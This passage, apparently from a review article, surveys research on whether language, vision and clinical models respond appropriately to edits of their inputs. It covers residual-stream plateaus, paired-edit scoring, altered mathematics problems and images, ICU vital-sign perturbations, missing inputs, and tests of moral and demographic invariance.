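Some evidence suggests that information is lost. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers in Llama 3.1 8B to find how a tiny perturbation to the first layer's input affects the last layer's output. The equivalent of only about seven of the 4,096 directions accounted for the response. In OLMo 3 7B, this number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. But the measure weights each direction by the square of its slope, so a few very steep directions can make the number small even if the model still responds to many others.

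The information is also unlikely to disappear completely. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard training, different prompts almost surely lead to different final activations. They found no exact matches in billions of comparisons across six models. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and sets no minimum size for the difference, so a difference can remain in the activations but be too small to affect the answer, and in that sense the information is lost.

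Even a sharp boundary between regions may not match a difference in meaning. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between the activations for different numbers in six models. The distances were unusually large from 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100, where the number of digits changes. Cacioli found no similar increase between cold and hot temperatures. The study did not test plateaus directly, but the result suggests that a model could group inputs by how they are written and respond too weakly to differences within a group.

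Normalisation is another possible cause of flat responses, because it rescales activations before each block. Tests that rotate activations without changing their length rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which normalisation just undoes a change in length. Shinkle and Heimersheim also found almost identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation. But other researchers had made that version by retraining a normal model, so it might have learned to reproduce the effect of the missing step.

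Whether a perturbation grows or shrinks also depends on its size. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the activations of LLaMA-2-7B. Noise equal to 1% of the activation's size shrank relative to the activation when they added it in the middle or late layers, but noise of 0.01% grew wherever they added it. They suggest that only larger perturbations engage normalisation, attention and saturation strongly enough to be absorbed, but they did not test these causes separately. In the small reasoning model that Jaca and colleagues studied, perturbations grew in the early layers, levelled off and shrank near the end, except where rounding held the smallest responses constant. Small differences within a plateau therefore do not always shrink steadily to zero.

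Unnatural inputs could also explain part of the effect. An activation rotated by 40° in a random direction probably corresponds to no text, so there is no correct output to compare with the model's response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might reflect a general learned robustness, or a tendency to return unusual activations to the range that real text produces, without correcting individual features.

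To separate these explanations, researchers would need a network with known features and correct answers. They could train a small transformer, with ordinary activation functions and normalisation, on a task that has more features than its residual stream has dimensions. They could then compare two changes of equal size to its activations. One would swap in the activation from a real input that differs in a single feature and has a different correct answer. The other would add only the kind of interference that other features produce.

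If the network is correcting errors, it should respond strongly to the feature but have a flat response to the interference. If it has lost the information, both responses should be flat and it should answer the real input wrongly. Training a second network from scratch without normalisation would test whether the plateaus require normalisation. If the plateaus help the network, altering the feedforward blocks to pass interference on should make it less accurate.

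## Edits to a prompt that should change the answer

Testers seldom know the correct response to a perturbed activation, but they can often work out the correct response to an edited prompt. Rewording "Is 91 divisible by 7?" as "Does 7 go into 91 without a remainder?" is a meaning-preserving edit, so the answer should still be "yes". Changing 91 to 92 is a meaning-changing edit, and the answer should become "no". Many robustness tests use only meaning-preserving edits, and a model can pass these tests by never changing its answer.

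### Scoring edits in pairs

Suppose a tester writes ten yes/no questions whose correct answer is "yes". For each one, the tester adds a reworded version, for which the answer is still "yes", and an altered version, for which it is "no". A model that always says "yes" scores 100% on the rewordings and 0% on the altered questions. Its average is 50%, the same as for a coin toss. A paired score gives credit for an item only when the model gets both versions right:

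paired score = (items with both versions right) / (all items)

| Model | Reworded questions right | Altered questions right | Average | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Always says "no" | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | 50% | about 25% |
| Makes a few mistakes | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 75% | 50% to 70% |

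The range in the last row depends on whether the mistakes occur on the same items. A model can still score 25% by guessing, so it is better to ask for open answers or require more than two correct answers per item. Testers should also ask the original question, because a model that can't solve it may fail the altered version for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Such tests became well known in language research in 2020. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually to change the correct answer. A model passes a set only if it gets every version right. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a testing method that distinguishes invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional tests, where it should move in a stated direction.

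A model's accuracy can stay stable across edits even when it is low. Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, gave 24 models, all now old, 108 simple logic questions about geometric figures in four versions. Most models did no better than a baseline of 51%, yet their results seldom differed significantly between versions. One version negated the questions, which reversed the correct answers. Stable accuracy on that version shows little about whether a model responded to the negation. If the correct answers are split about evenly between "yes" and "no", as the baseline suggests, a model that always says "yes" gets about half of them right before and after the reversal. Comparing a model's answers to each question and its negation would reveal this.

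### Mathematics problems that need a different method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, edited 279 hard problems from American high-school competitions in two ways. Both edits changed the answer while altering as little of the text as possible. After the simple edit, which usually replaced a number, the original method still worked. After the hard edit it did not. Twelve doctoral students wrote the new problems, and a second person checked every answer. The table gives the accuracy of four of the 18 models:

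| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

A model that simply repeated the original answers would have scored zero on the simple edits, so those results rule out this crudest kind of flat response. The drop in scores after hard edits is weaker evidence that models are insensitive to the edits than it looks, because the edited problems also require harder mathematics.

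To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues examined problems where a model had solved an easier version but failed the hard one. They read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. That is only eight and five solutions, but some are hard to explain any other way. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order and each must sit next to the previous presenter, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

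Such exact repeats were uncommon. In all but three models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers to hard versions matched the original answer. More often, a model kept an old assumption or method and reached a new wrong answer. One edit changed the task from finding all solutions to finding the smallest, but o1-mini still listed several in 5 of 20 attempts. A tester who looks only for unchanged answers will therefore miss many cases where a model failed to account for the edit.

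Showing the models the original problem and its solution first helped nearly all of them on problems with simple edits. On problems with hard edits, it corrected many errors but also introduced errors on problems the models had previously solved, so most gained less than five percentage points.

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a newer test that applies seven kinds of edit to mathematics problems. Six of them, such as typing errors and distracting details, preserve the answer. The seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest, so the model should report that no solution exists. The test judges a model by its largest drop in accuracy across the seven kinds. A model that handled the first six perfectly and always missed the contradiction would have an average drop of only 14% but a largest drop of 100%.

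### Pictures with an unfamiliar number of parts

Recall is easier to detect with pictures of familiar things, because the tester knows in advance which wrong answer a model would give from memory. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. They used image generators and drawing programs to make pictures such as a five-legged puma and an Adidas shoe with four stripes. People rejected any generated picture that was unclear.

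The models made no errors on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they were right 17% of the time and gave the familiar answer 76% of the time. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2%. When the researchers asked directly about the change, with questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models correctly answered "no" for only 25% of the altered pictures.

A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' image-processing parts could judge the number of legs with 95% accuracy, so the information had reached the models. Removing the background raised the models' own accuracy to 38%, which suggests that the surroundings help to trigger the familiar answer. Memory of famous objects is not the whole explanation, because the models made similar errors on new grids that the researchers drew with one cell breaking the pattern. More than half of the models' wrong counts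 for that cell followed the pattern of its neighbours.

A similar test with newer models gave better but still poor results. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears, and checked each pair by hand. They tested 16 models with multiple-choice questions and had 25 people look at each picture for a few seconds.

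| Who answered | Usual picture right | Altered picture right |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

These figures put Sonnet 5's paired score between 44.4% and 47.5%, which could not have been predicted from its high accuracy on usual pictures. Across all the models, 39.1% of answers to altered pictures gave the familiar count and only 11.4% gave another wrong number. If the models had just been bad at counting, their errors should have been spread more widely. They gave the familiar answer much more often when the edit removed a part (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added one (22% to 36%).

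Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself must trigger the familiar answer. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. The main tests ran with extended reasoning off. Turning it on in four open models added 3.8 points, but Alzahrani and colleagues did not report this test for Sonnet 5, which might gain more.

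In *SABRE*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a strict version of the paired score. In one part of their test, they replaced an expected object with an unexpected one, such as a laboratory microscope with a toaster, and asked whether each object was visible in the original and edited pictures. A model had to get all four yes/no questions right, which random guessing would do about 6% of the time. Six recent models scored between 0% and 10%. When the edit changed an object's material instead, they scored between 28% and 52%.

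These scores can't show how often current models overlook such changes, because Lan and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly.

Training models to make their answers depend on the edited detail helps, but only narrowly so far. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two small models scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' altered animals at first, and between 22% and 35% after training on simple drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs. Gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent.

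### Patients whose condition worsens

Paired edits also work for networks that take measurements instead of prompts. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, *Communications Medicine*, 2025) focuses on models that use 48 hours of intensive care readings to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The researchers took healthy readings from real patients, moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range, and checked whether the predicted risk rose above the alert threshold, which was 0.22 for the models in the main comparison.

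| Model | Alerts with one dangerous vital sign | Alerts with several |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| LSTM that first processes each vital sign separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Counting alerts hides the difference between a weak response and none. When body temperature fell below 34°C, the LSTM that separately processes vital signs raised its risk estimate only to between 0.01 and 0.08, far too low to cause an alert. Its estimate barely changed when blood glucose became abnormal. A breast-cancer survival model lowered its estimate as the tumour grew, but never enough to cross its threshold.

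Logistic regression's risk estimate moved in only one direction as a reading rose, so it could not flag both dangerously low and dangerously high values. When six vital signs were all too high, the model gave every patient a lower risk than the healthy patient whose record the researchers had started from.

The reference labels in this study are less exact than those in the tests with pictures. Doctors assessed only 18 of the roughly 177,500 artificial cases. The researchers labelled the rest from published normal ranges, counting a patient as a death if the readings stayed in a dangerous range. A real patient with one abnormal reading may well survive, especially with treatment, so it is safer to conclude that the predicted risk should have risen than that it should have passed 0.22. Even by this weaker standard, the flat response to glucose and the falling risk in logistic regression look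 like faults.

Part of the problem may be that the training data contained few extreme readings. Giving more weight to the patients who died, or adding artificial examples of them, did not fix it. A transformer responded more strongly than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and high temperatures. Pias and colleagues warn that standard robustness methods, which limit how fast an output can change, could make clinical models even less responsive. Training image classifiers against large perturbations made them similarly insensitive to changes that should have altered the output.

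### Answers when an input is missing

If a tester removes the picture that a question depends on, the model should say that it cannot answer. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that vision-language models often describe a picture anyway, and that these descriptions are not noticeably different from descriptions of real pictures. An explanation full of visual detail is therefore poor evidence that a model used its input.

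*Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for this behaviour by comparing a model's responses with and without the picture. This gives only indirect evidence about any one answer, since the picture may confirm what the question already suggests. Accuracy is no better a guide, because the answers to many test questions can be predicted from their wording. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) cites a case in which a leading model answered three quarters of the questions correctly without the pictures.

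That study also trained ten models to decline to answer when the picture is blank or does not match the question. After training, the models answered for 3% to 18% of unsuitable pictures, down from 45% to 88%, but they also sometimes declined to answer about valid pictures. A tester has to count those refusals too, since a model that declined every question would score perfectly on unsuitable pictures.

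Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked whether models know when a missing input matters. They withheld one of two inputs from ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each model what it would answer if it had both. Then they supplied the missing input and compared. The table gives the median share of answers that changed:

| Task | Answers that changed |
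|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and a diagram | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of camera views | 28.7% |
| Whether a function is odd or even, from text and a graph | 7.4% |

The models predicted far fewer changes than occurred, with a median prediction of at most 9.6% on any task. More answers changed than the model had predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input.

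These figures compare the model's answer with its own later answer, not the correct one, so a change could be for the worse. In the two mathematical tasks, both inputs carry the same information, so an ideal model would not change its answer, and any changes show unwanted sensitivity to the format. For films, adding or dropping one genre counts as a change, which partly explains the high figure. The researchers also told the models that they could repeat the current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed this hint for two models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across that and three other rewordings, the actual rate still exceeded the predicted one in 52 of 64 cases, so the wording explains only part of the gap.

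### Moral questions without an answer key

People often disagree about the right answer to a moral question but may still agree that some details are irrelevant to it. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) used this kind of agreement to test eight models on 1,000 short moral cases. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then added an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat history and asked again. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

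The researchers used a separate network to turn the lists into vectors, then calculated how similar the vectors were. The average similarity between a model's lists with and without the additions was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Each model's lists for unrelated cases were clearly less alike, with a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69.

Kilov and colleagues call invariance necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, because a model that gave the same generic list every time would appear perfectly invariant. Their comparison with unrelated cases partly guards against this. Such a model would give similar lists for unrelated cases too, so its two similarity scores would be equal. But unrelated cases differ in almost everything, so the comparison can't show whether a model's list would change if one important fact were different, for example if a person who took some money turned out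 to own it. Testing that would require meaning-changing edits and some agreement about how the list should change.

The additions significantly changed the number of features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content differently, but they accept that the similarity score may be too coarse to detect a real shift in moral content.

### Personal details that should make no difference

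A flat response is correct for some edits. A patient's race should not change the answer to a medical question when it is irrelevant, but a change in the patient's weight may change the correct dose of a drug. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested both kinds of edit with six mostly small or older language models and 150 questions from a medical examination.

Adding a sentence that gave the patient's race and sex changed 20.3% of answers. Some of these changes may have been justified, since sex is sometimes medically relevant. Others may have been caused by age, because the added sentence usually made the patient 45 years old if the question gave no age, even in a case about a newborn.

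Each model had to write the smallest realistic change to a question that would make another answer correct, and then answer the new question. In one successful attempt, a model changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which raised the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner, from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 25.3% of attempts succeeded. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts. This task is harder than responding to an edit someone else has written, so the gap between the two scores does not directly measure a lack of sensitivity. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 edits, including some of its own. MedGemma judged the rest, and no doctor checked either model's judgements.

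A model can also change its explanation while keeping the same answer. Purkayastha and colleagues measured this separately and had a language model check the explanations for stereotypes. In one case, a model chose the same option for all six descriptions of the patient but explained its choice differently, and the checking model found no stereotypes in any of the explanations. Different wording is therefore not evidence of bias by itself, though it is a reason to examine the explanations more closely.

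Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to train models to ignore race and gender only where they are irrelevant. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in one of these details, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Experts helped write the labelling rules, and language models applied them. Without the labels, training could teach a model to ignore race and gender everywhere, including where a good answer depends on them.

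Demir and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests miss much of the problem, because two open-ended answers can differ in tone or hidden assumptions even when the model would pick the same option from a list. They compare the two sets of answers using scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Requiring identical wording would be too strict, since a change of pronoun is harmless.

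Those scores are not directly comparable across prompts. Suppose the answers to a prompt about a woman average 5 and those to the same prompt about a man average 4. The reward model may give higher scores to any answer that follows the prompt about a woman. To check, the researchers rewrite the answers about the man to refer to a woman, then score them under the prompt about a woman. If they now average 5, the gap came from the prompt. If they still average 4, the answers differ in quality, and the training penalises the difference.

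Demir and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher reward scores, improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. Their methods reduced these differences without lowering quality, and the models still adapted their answers when the personal detail was relevant. However, equal average scores do not guarantee equal treatment. If a model advised a woman to talk to her manager and a man in the same position to consult a lawyer, the reward model might rate both answers equally.
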